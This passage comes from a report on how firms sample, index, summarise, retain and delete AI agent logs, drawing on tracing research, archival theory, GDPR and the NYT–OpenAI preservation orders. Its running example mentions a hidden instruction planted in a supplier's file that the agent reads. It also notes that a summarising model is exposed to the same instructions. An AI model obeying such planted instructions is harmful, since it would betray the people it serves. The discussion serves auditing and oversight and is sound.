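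Agents can also choose the sampling policy. The agent in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) compares the cost of storage with the loss of detail, recommends a policy to the user and then carries out the deletion. Its mistakes in testing included calling the wrong cost tool and trying an invalid sampling rate of zero, so a person should probably approve the policy before the agent applies it.

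### Storing what is common once

The methods described so far either keep a record or discard it. Huang and colleagues found that this worked poorly at Alibaba. Over 30 days in which the company combined head and tail sampling, 27% of analysts' queries for traces returned nothing because the sampler had discarded the trace. In one case, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known at the time which ones they would need. The study counts failed searches rather than failed investigations, but it is direct evidence that sensible rules discarded many records that people later wanted.

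Mint, the system they built in response, keeps something from every request. It works in four steps.

1. It splits each span into a pattern, which many spans share, and the values that vary. A database query's pattern might be its wording, and its values the customer number and the city.
2. It stores each pattern once, along with the order in which the steps occurred. In one service, 146,985 traces reduced to eight patterns.
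3. It records which traces followed which pattern in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a real one.
4. It sends the varying values to permanent storage only for selected traces, including those with unusual values or rare sequences of steps.

In tests on two open-source applications, Mint reduced storage to an average of 2.7% of the full amount and network traffic to 4.2%. It kept full detail only for the 5% of requests that the researchers had marked as abnormal. For the rest, an analyst gets an approximate trace, with text values masked and numbers replaced by ranges. By default, each range's upper limit is three times its lower limit, so a delay of 100 milliseconds appears as between 81 and 243 milliseconds.

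Approximate traces were useful for diagnosis. The researchers planted 56 faults in the two applications and gave each recording system the same amount of storage. Three automated diagnosis methods ranked the right cause first about half the time with Mint's records and about a quarter of the time with the other systems' records. The methods identify a fault by comparing it with normal behaviour, and the older samplers had discarded most of the normal traces.

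For each run of the folder agent, a system like Mint would record that the agent listed a folder, opened ten files, obtained approval and sent an email. A run that skipped the approval would follow a rare pattern, so the system would be more likely to keep it in full. But if a run followed the usual steps and emailed the wrong person, the record would show an email with the recipient masked. Action coverage would be complete, but record fidelity would be low for the field needed to identify the mistake. A firm could exempt recipients from masking, but it would have to anticipate the need.

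The savings may also be smaller for agents. *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out that traditional service traces mostly record calls whose format programmers fixed in advance, while an agent generates new inputs and outputs at every step. The sequence of tools may repeat from run to run, but the text of an email or a plan usually doesn't, and Mint saves little on text that occurs only once.

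### Making the record searchable

The most precise indexes use structured fields, such as the tool or the recipient. OpenTelemetry is developing standard names for these fields. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each run gets a top-level span for the agent, and further spans for model calls and tool calls record details such as token counts. The names were still experimental in mid-2026, so a firm that searches several years of logs may have to translate between versions.

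The standard leaves content capture off by default, according to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure. A firm could easily overlook this and later find that it has a record of when its agent called a model, but not of the prompts or replies.

Indexed fields take up space, and choosing them takes some judgement. Dapper's index was only 26% smaller than the compressed traces. Google began with separate indexes for machines and services, but merged them after finding that engineers rarely looked up a machine without also having a service in mind. About 200 engineers used Dapper's interface on a typical weekday, which supports the claim that people use a small, well-organised record. But the index didn't cover the notes programmers added to traces, so one team that wanted to search its notes had to write a special program or read traces one by one.

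Text search finds words the agent read or wrote, but the investigator must know which words to look for. Embedding search can find a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists, and the software returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. A search for "sent to the wrong client" might then find "the attachment went to another customer". The index can be large. Uncompressed, a list of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes 4 KB, about twice the size of a 500-token passage. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation* also cautions that embeddings can miss whether one statement follows from another and whether a number is correct, so an investigator who needs to distinguish a refund of $500 from one of $5,000 should search the field that records the amount.

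Labels record a judgement about a run, such as "user complained" or "agent retried after a refusal". Simple rules can assign some labels, and a model can assign others. *Introducing Signals* (Komesarook, 2026) announces a commercial tool in which a developer defines a label once, with a prompt and an output format, and then applies it to past or future traces. Labelling past traces largely answers the complaint that nobody knows in advance what to look for, as long as the firm still has the text of those traces.

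### Summaries, and what they lose

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, an early system for learning from conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The system converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. The system omits groups with too few users. Anthropic used Clio to study how people used Claude and to look for coordinated misuse, such as networks of accounts producing spam.

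Clio was designed to show patterns while protecting individuals, so on its own it's a poor model for an audit log. Its rule that hides small groups protects a user with an unusual problem, but it would also hide an incident that happened once.

Later tools link their findings more closely to the evidence. *Insights Generator* (2026) uses models to test hypotheses about a large collection of agent traces. Its instructions require at least eight pieces of evidence for each finding, each with a trace identifier, an exact quotation and an explanation. They also forbid generalising from comparisons of fewer than twenty traces. Readers can open a trace to check a quotation in context, but if the firm has deleted the trace, they have only the quotation the model chose.

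Other tools summarise a single long run. *Atlas* (2026) presents a research agent's work as a map, in which each turn is a node and branches show the directions the agent pursued and the alternatives. One participant in its user study reviewed a run of an hour and a half that had retrieved 207 papers and generated 40 experiments. Few people would read all of that in full, so the map makes review more practical, but it was meant to guide people through the full record rather than replace it.

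A summary of the folder run might read: "The agent summarised ten documents and emailed the result to the project team after approval." Even if accurate, this omits the hidden instruction in file seven, because the agent ignored it and the summary's author had no reason to mention it. It also omits a first draft that the policy check blocked and the addresses that made up "the project team". When the supplier discloses months later that its documents contained hidden instructions, a search of the summaries finds nothing. If each run's record had included a field with the fingerprint of every file the agent opened, a search would have found every affected run. The fingerprints would take up a few dozen bytes per file.

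Summaries can also be wrong, and nobody can correct them without the transcript. A model that reads a malicious document while summarising a run is exposed to the same hidden instructions as the agent. A firm that plans to delete transcripts should therefore keep the fields likely to settle a dispute exactly as the software recorded them, and treat the summary as an aid to finding runs.

### The archivists' dispute over selection

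Archivists argued for much of the twentieth century about appraisal, which means deciding which records have enough lasting value to keep. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist who published an influential manual in 1922, thought that archivists shouldn't do it. He valued records as evidence because officials had produced them in the course of business, without later historians in mind. An archivist who chose among them would bring his own interests and those of his time into the evidence. Jenkinson didn't want to keep everything, but he thought the office that created the records should decide what to destroy, based on its own practical needs.

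Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, argued for selecting records in the 1950s, because the American government had produced far more paper than any archive could hold or any historian could read. He thought trained archivists should have a leading part in the selection. He distinguished a record's value to the office that made it from its value to everyone else. A file the office no longer needs may still be valuable to others because it shows how the office reached its decisions, or contains information about people and events available nowhere else. Schellenberg wanted archivists to study how the office worked and consult specialists before deciding what to keep.

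Jenkinson's solution of leaving selection to the office that created the records is weak for agent logs, because that office is the firm an auditor may be investigating. His concern about bias is still valid. A rule that keeps only the runs people consider risky today may discard runs that an auditor in three years would consider risky. Random sampling avoids that bias because nobody judges the content, but it discards most of the serious cases. Risk-weighted sampling is closer to Schellenberg's approach, and it depends on whether the people who set the weights understand what the agent does.

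A firm can combine the two by keeping every run above some level of risk and a random share of the rest, as in the example with 100,000 runs. Schellenberg's position also implies that someone outside the team that runs the agent should have a say in the rule. If the firm keeps each version of the rule with its date, author and sampling rates, an auditor can at least check whether the rule changed shortly before an inquiry began.

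## The case for deleting by default

Advocates of deletion think a firm should delete the records of a run after a short, fixed period unless it has a specific reason to keep them. Their argument starts with the people the records describe. An agent's log contains what those people wrote and what others wrote about them, and few of them agreed to be in it. Jenkinson and Schellenberg, by contrast, both judged a record by its use to officials or historians, though they disagreed about who should select records.

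### Forgetting as the normal state

The best-known argument for digital forgetting, the deliberate expiry or deletion of records, is *Delete* (2009), by the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. He writes that for humans "forgetting has been the norm and remembering the exception" (quoted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews). Recording, storing and finding information used to take time and money, so people kept what they thought worth the effort and lost the rest. Cheap storage, better search and global networks have reversed this. Computers now save things by default, and people have to decide to delete them.

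Mayer-Schönberger thinks this harms people in two ways. First, as the information scholar Blanchette explains in a review of the book, institutions gain a lasting power advantage over the individuals whose records they hold, and people who expect a remark to stay on record for decades may censor themselves. Second, old facts stay as easy to find as new ones, so people judge one another by things that no longer matter. One of the book's opening cases is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist. In 2006 a US border guard searched for his name online, found an accurate article in which he mentioned having taken LSD in the 1960s, and refused him entry.

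In the book, Mayer-Schönberger considers several remedies, including refusing to share information, stronger privacy rights, and software that enforces rules on how others may use the information. He finds each insufficient and adds his own, an expiry date attached to every piece of information. Anyone saving a file would have to enter how long to keep it, along with its name and location. He proposes combining expiry dates with other remedies, and intends them largely to make people think about how long information stays useful.

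Herbert Burkert, who reviewed the book for Jotwell and disclosed that its author was an old friend, takes from it the broader point that laws rest on unstated assumptions about what is practical. When technology removes a practical limit, people have to decide whether they valued the limit or merely put up with it. This applies well to agent logs, because no firm could previously keep a word-for-word copy of everything an office assistant read, so nobody had to decide whether it should.

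Reviewers agreed more with Mayer-Schönberger's diagnosis than with his remedy. Parsons agreed that people need to get much better at deleting data, but thought it badly wrong to pass laws building forgetting into every data format and operating system. Blanchette objected to the premise that digital memory is perfect. File formats become obsolete, disks fail, and every archive leaves things out, so a digital record is less complete and less durable than Mayer-Schönberger assumes. This weakens the claim that nothing is ever lost, but a patchy archive can still contain the one item that harms someone like Feldmar.

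Whoever sets an expiry date also has to predict when the information will stop mattering, and supporters of comprehensive recording say nobody can do that. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to delete a record that someone later needs or to keep one that someone later misuses.

### What total capture delivered

Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell argued the opposite in *Total Recall*, published the same year. Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, had spent years digitising his papers and recording his daily life, a practice known as lifelogging. He said he kept everything because someday he would need "to refind at least one old item", as quoted in Xconomy's *Microsoft's Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010). He expected companies to do the same. Blanchette quotes him as writing, "I don't see how corporate e-memory destruction policies can continue."

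Bell answered fears of surveillance by saying that millions of individuals and private bodies, not a central authority, would control the recording equipment. That may reassure people who record themselves, but it is less reassuring for people who appear in an agent's log, because the agent's operator holds the record and the people in it may not know it exists.

In *Beyond Total Capture* (2010), Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker found little evidence that existing lifelogging systems helped people recollect experiences, reminisce about them, retrieve documents, reflect on patterns in their lives, or remember what they had meant to do. Few people used the systems, even in the laboratories that built them. Poor search tools didn't seem to be the reason, since systems for recording meetings had sophisticated search and still attracted few users. Pictures from a neck-worn camera did help people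 recall their days, but the benefit fell off rapidly after three months. Recordings of lectures did not significantly improve students' grades, and people with thousands of digital photos never looked at most of them.

Sellen and Whittaker included a narrower system, Filochat, among the successes they reported. Filochat was tested at Hewlett-Packard in the early 1990s and linked recordings of meetings to the notes a person took at the time. It beat both paper notes and dictaphones at finding what people had said, and its users valued it for writing accurate minutes. Sellen and Whittaker concluded that designers should focus on situations where memory is known to fail and stop trying to capture everything.

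Sellen and Whittaker's findings support the claim that most of what people save goes unused. They don't show that an audit log is useless, because a log that nobody has opened this year may still settle a dispute when someone makes a claim next year. But Sellen and Whittaker deliberately left privacy out of their assessment, and including it would make total capture look worse, since a thief can use an archive even if its owner never opens it.

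### A message designed to expire

An expiry date has little effect unless it applies to every copy. Email providers back up messages and recipients forward them, so other copies may remain after a sender deletes her own. In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues tried to make all copies of a message unreadable at the same moment. In their example, Ann emails a friend about a possible divorce and doesn't want her husband's lawyer to obtain the message from the email provider years later.

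Vanish encrypts the message with a random key that Ann never sees. By default it splits the key into ten shares. Any seven are enough to rebuild the key, while six or fewer reveal nothing about it. Vanish then destroys its copy of the key and scatters the shares across a public file-sharing network of about a million computers. The encrypted message includes the information needed to find the shares. Computers on this network discard stored data after eight hours. Until then, Ann's friend can collect seven shares and read the message. After that nobody can, even with a copy of the encrypted email and all of Ann's passwords.

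The design fails if someone copies the shares before they expire. By September 2009, two months after the release, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues had shown how to do this. Their attack, described in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, exploited the way the network copies data to neighbouring computers, including new arrivals, so that nothing disappears when one machine goes offline. They joined under many false identities, saved what their neighbours sent them, and changed identity every few minutes. At three minutes per identity, one program could occupy 160 positions in the network within the eight hours.

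Nor does the attacker need to see every share. If the chance of seeing any one share is *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least seven of the ten is

P = Σ C(10, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 10

An attacker who sees half of Vanish's key shares can read about 17% of messages. That rises to 88% with 80% of the shares and nearly 99% with 90%. Wolchok and colleagues recovered the keys to more than 99% of messages and estimated that doing so for a year would cost $5,900, while Vanish's designers had estimated $860,000.

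The designers then worked with the network's developer to limit the copying and the false identities. According to University of Washington slides, this made the attack a hundred times harder. The designers also released a version that split keys across two networks, according to the university's project page. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that public networks of this kind could ever protect the keys well, and worried that people who trusted Vanish would write more freely and delete less themselves.

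A firm has an easier task with its own agent logs, because it controls the main copy and can destroy the key itself. But log text spreads much as email does. A monitoring vendor receives a copy, an engineer pastes part of a transcript into a bug report, and a developer saves some runs as test cases. Deleting the main archive after 30 days doesn't remove these copies. Vanish also assumes that its users would rather lose a message too early than let a stranger read it, whereas someone investigating an agent would usually prefer the opposite.

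### Other people's data in the log

Much of what an office agent reads concerns people who never used it. A project folder might contain a colleague's sick note and a client's bank details. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who requests a task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. Each can leave something sensitive in the log. A request to an outside service may include an access token, which works like a password, and a configuration file opened by a coding agent may hold several.

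Copying this material into a log removes some of the protection it had. Every engineer who debugs the agent can read the sick note in the transcript, although only the personnel department can open it in the document store. The copy also remains in the transcript after the department deletes the original. A thief who breaks into the log gets material the agent collected from the document store, the mail server and the customer database, without having to break into each one.

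The longer a firm keeps its logs, the more a thief can take. At 2,000 runs a month, a firm that deletes its logs after a month exposes about 2,000 runs in a single theft, while one that keeps them for five years exposes 120,000. Those logs can include a client's medical history, which can't be replaced the way a stolen access token can.

The earlier calculation compared 0.03 cents of storage with a possible loss of $300,000, but left out the risk of theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the archive, and that a theft would cause an average of $1 of harm per run. Keeping a run's record for a year then costs an extra cent on average, more than thirty times the cost of storage. The record is worth keeping only if the chance of needing it exceeds about one in 29 million, up from one in a billion.

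On these invented figures, the firm would probably still keep the run, so the case for deletion can't rest on the firm's costs alone. Most of the harm from keeping it falls on people outside the firm, who may gain nothing from the firm's ability to answer questions later. By deciding this way, the firm can trade their privacy for its own convenience, which European law restricts.

### Limits in European law

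Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out principles for handling personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the organisation's purposes. Storage limitation allows the organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as those purposes require. Both depend on purpose limitation, which requires the organisation to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them.

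The article doesn't specify a number of days. A firm might keep transcripts for 90 days to investigate security incidents, and defend that period with evidence of how long its incidents take to come to light. Keeping them in case someone has a question one day would be harder to defend, since that reason would justify any period. This directly conflicts with the argument for comprehensive recording.

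The GDPR does, however, allow firms to keep personal data for longer for public-interest archives, research and statistics, with safeguards, and it doesn't apply to data that no longer identifies anyone. Article 5 also requires a firm to be able to show that it has followed its data-protection principles. A firm that had deleted every record of its agent's actions would struggle to show how the agent had handled personal data.

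The EU's Court of Justice ruled on indiscriminate retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use them to investigate serious crime. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

The court accepted that these records were valuable to investigators, but it struck the directive down. The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It set no objective limits on the authorities' access and did not require a court or independent body to approve it beforehand. It also fixed the retention period without distinguishing between kinds of data by how useful they were. The court thought retention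 on this scale was likely to make people feel they were under constant surveillance.

Like the National Research Council, the court recognised that bulk records can be useful, but it ruled that usefulness was not enough. The ruling concerned a legal duty on companies serving nearly the whole population, and it doesn't make a firm's log of its own agent unlawful. It does suggest that deleting the text and keeping an index won't remove every privacy objection, since the directive hadn't covered the content of communications.

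### How stored chats became evidence

Stored records can be used for purposes that the people in them did not foresee. In late 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York for copyright infringement over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to find out how it used their work. A long-running log of an agent's work could become evidence in the same way as users' conversations with ChatGPT.

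On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves. The Times argued that the data might contain evidence for its case. According to Windows Report, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users".

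The duty lasted about four and a half months. After the two sides reached an agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from September 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts.

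A second dispute concerned a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers (those who connect their own software to OpenAI's models), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, then accepted its offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. It argued that the others were irrelevant and that disclosing them would needlessly invade users' privacy.

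Wang rejected the proposal in November, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and one test is whether the copying harms the market for the original. Conversations that reproduce no articles can still help show whether people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. Wang also considered the sample relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but he thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected those interests well enough. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

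All 20 million conversations were older than the preservation order, so OpenAI must already have had them when Wang issued it. If it had deleted every conversation after 30 days, the sample could not have existed, though users would also have lost their chat histories. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

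OpenAI later used the sample in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of October 23, 2026, in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers had won the argument over disclosure, but on November 2 they were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

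Supporters of deletion can argue that millions of private conversations became evidence in a dispute that did not involve the people who wrote them. Supporters of retention can answer that, without the logs, neither side could have counted how often ChatGPT copied an article. The count needed only a random sample of well under 1% of the logs, which favours keeping only a selection of logs when the question is how often something happens.

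### Whom deletion protects

An agent's log records the operator's conduct as well as other people's private affairs, so deleting it can protect the operator from scrutiny. The publishers have accused OpenAI of something like this. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish it for "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and, for two years, concealing tools that could search for the publishers' content. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that it had not violated the preservation order.

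These allegations don't show that OpenAI deleted anything improperly, but they illustrate why outsiders have trouble telling whether a company deletes logs to protect its users or to protect itself. The company can give the same explanation in either case, and the records that might have shown its motive are gone.

Blanchette notes that companies can already forget in a way that individuals can't. Their lawyers and records managers follow schedules for destroying documents, and these schedules help define what the company can be held liable for. Mayer-Schönberger's argument about power can therefore also support keeping records. A customer whose address an agent disclosed has less power than the firm that ran the agent, and the log may be her only proof. A legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion because of a dispute, can't protect records that the firm has already deleted.

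A firm that deletes every run's log after the same fixed period still chooses that period, and it could make it shorter than customers usually take to complain. So some people who accept the privacy argument would keep the record and limit what others can learn from it.

### Alternatives to deletion

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a record and keeps the rest. It works best for access tokens. No auditor needs a working password, so software can replace each token with a fingerprint before writing the log. Addresses are harder, because the customer may be asking whether the agent sent hers to someone. The software can replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. An auditor with the key can compute the code for the customer's address and search for it, while a thief without the key sees only codes. (If the software used no key, the thief could compute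 codes for a list of known addresses and look for matches.)

Free text is harder still to redact, because a transcript that mentions a person's job, town and illness may identify her without giving her name, and automatic redaction can easily miss this. Data that the firm can link back to a person remains personal data under the GDPR, so the firm still needs a retention period for it.

Restricted access leaves the text intact but controls who may read it. Blanchette's example is the Brobeck Closed Archive, which holds several million records (about 1.5 terabytes) from a bankrupt law firm that served thousands of internet start-ups. Legal privilege and confidentiality may keep most of it closed to historians forever, but its organisers argued that researchers could still use it to answer statistical questions without disclosing any client's secrets. Similarly, a company could let staff search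 the index of old transcripts freely but require an independent person to approve each request to open the text. That would meet one of the objections in *Digital Rights Ireland*, though someone could still steal the archive.

The firm can also limit what the log may be used for. It might allow investigations of incidents and complaints but forbid staff appraisals, advertising and the training of new models. Such a rule can be hard for outsiders to check, a new owner may want to change it, and a court can override it. In the OpenAI case, the judges relied on redaction and restricted access to protect ChatGPT's users, but the conversations still went to the opposing side in a lawsuit the users had no part in.

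## Keeping everything briefly and an index for longer

A firm can combine the policies described so far by recording every action, keeping the full text of every run for a few weeks, and then keeping only an index entry for each run for a year or more. If a person or an automated monitor flags a run before its text is deleted, the firm copies the whole run to long-term storage. The firm hopes that most questions will either come up within weeks or need only a few fields, such as the recipient and the approver. Deleting the text also reduces what a thief could steal from the archive, from five years of private text to about a month of it plus any flagged runs.

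If a client complains before the text expires, the firm can read the whole run and save it. If the complaint comes later, the firm is in the same position as the second firm described earlier, which could name an email's recipients but not show its text.

Network security teams have worked this way for years. Their closest equivalent to a transcript is a packet capture, a full copy of the traffic crossing a network. A 2021 US government rule required federal agencies to keep event logs for 30 months, 12 of them in storage they could search instantly, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. But the National Archives schedule requires agencies to destroy packet captures after 72 hours unless they have a reason to keep them longer. A spokesperson for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) that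 three days gives investigators time to check whether an alert is real and limits the cost of storage.

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, rescinded the 2021 rule and said that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, though the memo's maturity table lists only three searchable months at the level agencies are required to reach.

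AI companies use similar tiers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, lets the company keep the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. For agent logs, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging records for 7 to 14 days, operational records for 30 to 90 days, and records that auditors or courts may need for one to seven years.

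### Saving a record after the event

The combined scheme depends on being able to save a full record after something has gone wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) call this retroactive sampling in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, and they built a system, Hindsight, that does it for requests passing through a company's services. Tail sampling also waits for the outcome, but it first sends every record to a central collector. Zhang and colleagues noticed that most of the overhead comes from sending and processing the data, while writing it to a machine's own memory adds little. Hindsight therefore leaves the data there until someone needs it.

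1. Each request gets an identifier. Every machine that handles the request writes full details to a fixed block of its own memory, 1 GB by default.
2. As the memory fills, the machine discards the requests it has gone longest without seeing.
3. If the application detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger containing the request's identifier.
4. A coordinator finds the other machines involved by following "breadcrumbs", addresses that the request left along its route. Each machine then sets aside its part of the record.
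5. The machines send those parts to permanent storage.

The main test used 93 simulated services modelled on Alibaba's, with 1% of requests marked as rare cases. Hindsight saved 99 to 100% of the rare cases at every load, and its peak throughput was within 3.5% of that of a system with no tracing. Head sampling at 1% saved about 1% of them. Tail sampling saved nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because its collector couldn't keep up. Tail sampling also sent up to 78 MB a second over the network, compared with at most 2.6 MB for Hindsight.

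These results give little evidence about whether a trigger would recognise a problem. The researchers picked the rare cases at random and fired a trigger for each one, so the 99% is the share of flagged requests that Hindsight recovered. A firm that flags half of its bad runs in time would save only about half of them, even if recovery works almost perfectly.

A trigger can also save records of related requests. In one test, Zhang and colleagues sent ten slow requests to a file system, and an ordinary request got stuck in the queue behind the first. The delay fired a trigger that also saved the records of the preceding requests, including the slow one that caused it. For agents, a flag on one run could similarly save the records of its parent, its subagents and any other run that had opened the same file. Otherwise, if a run leaked an address on another run's instruction, the firm might lose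 the record of the run that gave the instruction.

The time before a machine overwrites its data is called the event horizon. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when triggers fire late. With 100 MB of memory per machine, Hindsight still saved over 90% of the requested records after a three-second delay, but less than 20% after 6.4 seconds. The default 1 GB gives an event horizon of about a minute. Agent runs arrive far more slowly than web requests, and a firm can store them on disk, so its event horizon can be weeks. Records are still lost abruptly after that, and the whole record can be recovered only until the first of the systems involved overwrites its part.

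### A schedule for a million runs a day

Suppose an operator has a million runs a day. Assume that a transcript takes 5 MB, which is more than the stores measured earlier for a four-step task and less than the 20 MB of a hundred-call run that saves every prompt in full. Assume also that the index takes 0.5 MB a run, enough for about a thousand compact records. Once the schedule has been running for two years, the operator holds:

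transcripts: 1,000,000 × 5 MB × 30 days = 150 TB

index: 1,000,000 × 0.5 MB × 730 days = 365 TB

The total is 515 TB, about 14% of the 3,650 TB needed to keep every transcript for two years. At the $0.50 per GiB a month used earlier for Alibaba, storage would cost about $240,000 a month instead of $1.7 million.

The index accounts for 71% of the total. It is a tenth the size of a transcript, but the operator keeps it 24 times as long. Shortening the transcript period therefore saves less than making the index smaller.

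| Index per run | Index for two years | Total with 30 days of transcripts | Share of 3,650 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 KB | 365 TB | 515 TB | 14.1% |
| 50 KB | 36.5 TB | 186.5 TB | 5.1% |
| 5 KB | 3.65 TB | 153.65 TB | 4.2% |

A 50 KB index holds about a hundred actions at 512 bytes each, and the folder agent's thirteen actions would need less than 7 KB. With a 50 KB index, the operator could keep transcripts for 90 days and still use less space than in the first row. Shrinking the index further would save little, because the transcripts would already take up most of the space.

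Embeddings would make the index much larger, adding about 10 MB a run, because they take up twice as much space as the text. The operator could instead keep them only as long as the transcripts and leave exact fields in the long-term index. Each 1% of runs that the operator flags and keeps in full for two years requires another 35 TB.

The saving depends on transcripts being much larger than index entries, which isn't true of the coding agents described earlier. Privacy would have to be the reason to delete their transcripts early.

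### Deleting text from a tamper-evident log

A tamper-evident log is supposed to reveal any deletion, yet this scheme deletes most of the text. AWS recommends storing compliance logs where nobody can alter them and removing personal details before writing. But then the firm also loses, from the first day, details that an investigator might need. A firm that wants those details for a month can store the text separately, as the two-part recorder described earlier does, and chain only the compact records:

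fingerprint = H(text)

link = H(previous link, compact record including the fingerprint)

Here H is the hash function. The links depend on the text only through its fingerprint, so the firm can delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor with an independently held copy of the latest link can still check that nobody has removed or reordered the compact records since.

If a client kept the agent's email, the auditor can compute the fingerprint of the client's copy and compare it with the one in the log. A match shows that the copy is identical to what the firm recorded. Even a footer added by a mail program changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the client's copy is false. The firm can reduce this problem by fingerprinting the body and each attachment separately.

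A digital signature shows who vouched for a record, but neither a signature nor a hash shows that the record's contents are true. If an approval server signs the hash of a draft, an auditor can later confirm that the server approved exactly that draft, provided someone still has the draft.

A hash can also reveal what the firm deleted. If the text was just an email address, a thief could find it by hashing a list of guesses until one matched, as with the unkeyed codes mentioned earlier. Longer text is safer unless most of it is predictable, as in a standard letter where only the amount changes. Under the GDPR, a surviving hash is still personal data if someone could reasonably be expected to link it to a person. The rest of the compact record can provide that link, since a hash stored beside a customer's name is information about that customer.

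To prevent guessing, the software can add a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and delete the number along with the text. But after that, nobody can check the client's copy against the fingerprint. The firm could solve this by giving her the number when it sends the email. She could then prove a match later, and a stranger with only the log still couldn't guess the content.

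The other method is to encrypt each run's transcript with a different key, store the keys separately, and destroy each key when its transcript is due to expire. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups and copies in storage that nobody can alter. Two years of 32-byte keys for a million runs a day would take only about 23 GB. As with Vanish, the method fails if someone has copied the key or pasted the text elsewhere. Destroying a run's key to erase one customer's details also erases the rest of the transcript.

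Anyone who can destroy keys can destroy evidence, so the firm needs controls on deletion. Vought asks for regular hashing of logs at the second-highest level of maturity, and for "two-gate approvals" at the highest level when an agency retires logs. The term presumably means that two people or offices must agree.

### Different records for different readers

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose that different people should see different parts of the same record. They reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Thirty-seven of the 63 documents clearly described logs or other traces of an agent's actions, but only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action. One person did most of the coding, and the count covers what the documents describe, not what companies do in private. Shi and DiFranzo argue that more logging can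 look like accountability while giving the people affected no way to get a mistake corrected.

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier that every view of the action uses. They think retention should depend on the reader's role and the kind of action, but they don't suggest retention periods. The periods below are one way to fit their proposal to the schedule above.

| Reader | What they see | Illustrative period |
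|---|---|---|
| Developer | The detailed run, including errors | 30 days |
| User | Consequential actions and their current state | 1 year |
| Auditor | Permissions, policy and model versions, checkpoints and overrides | 2 years |
| Affected person | The action involving them, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy | 2 years |

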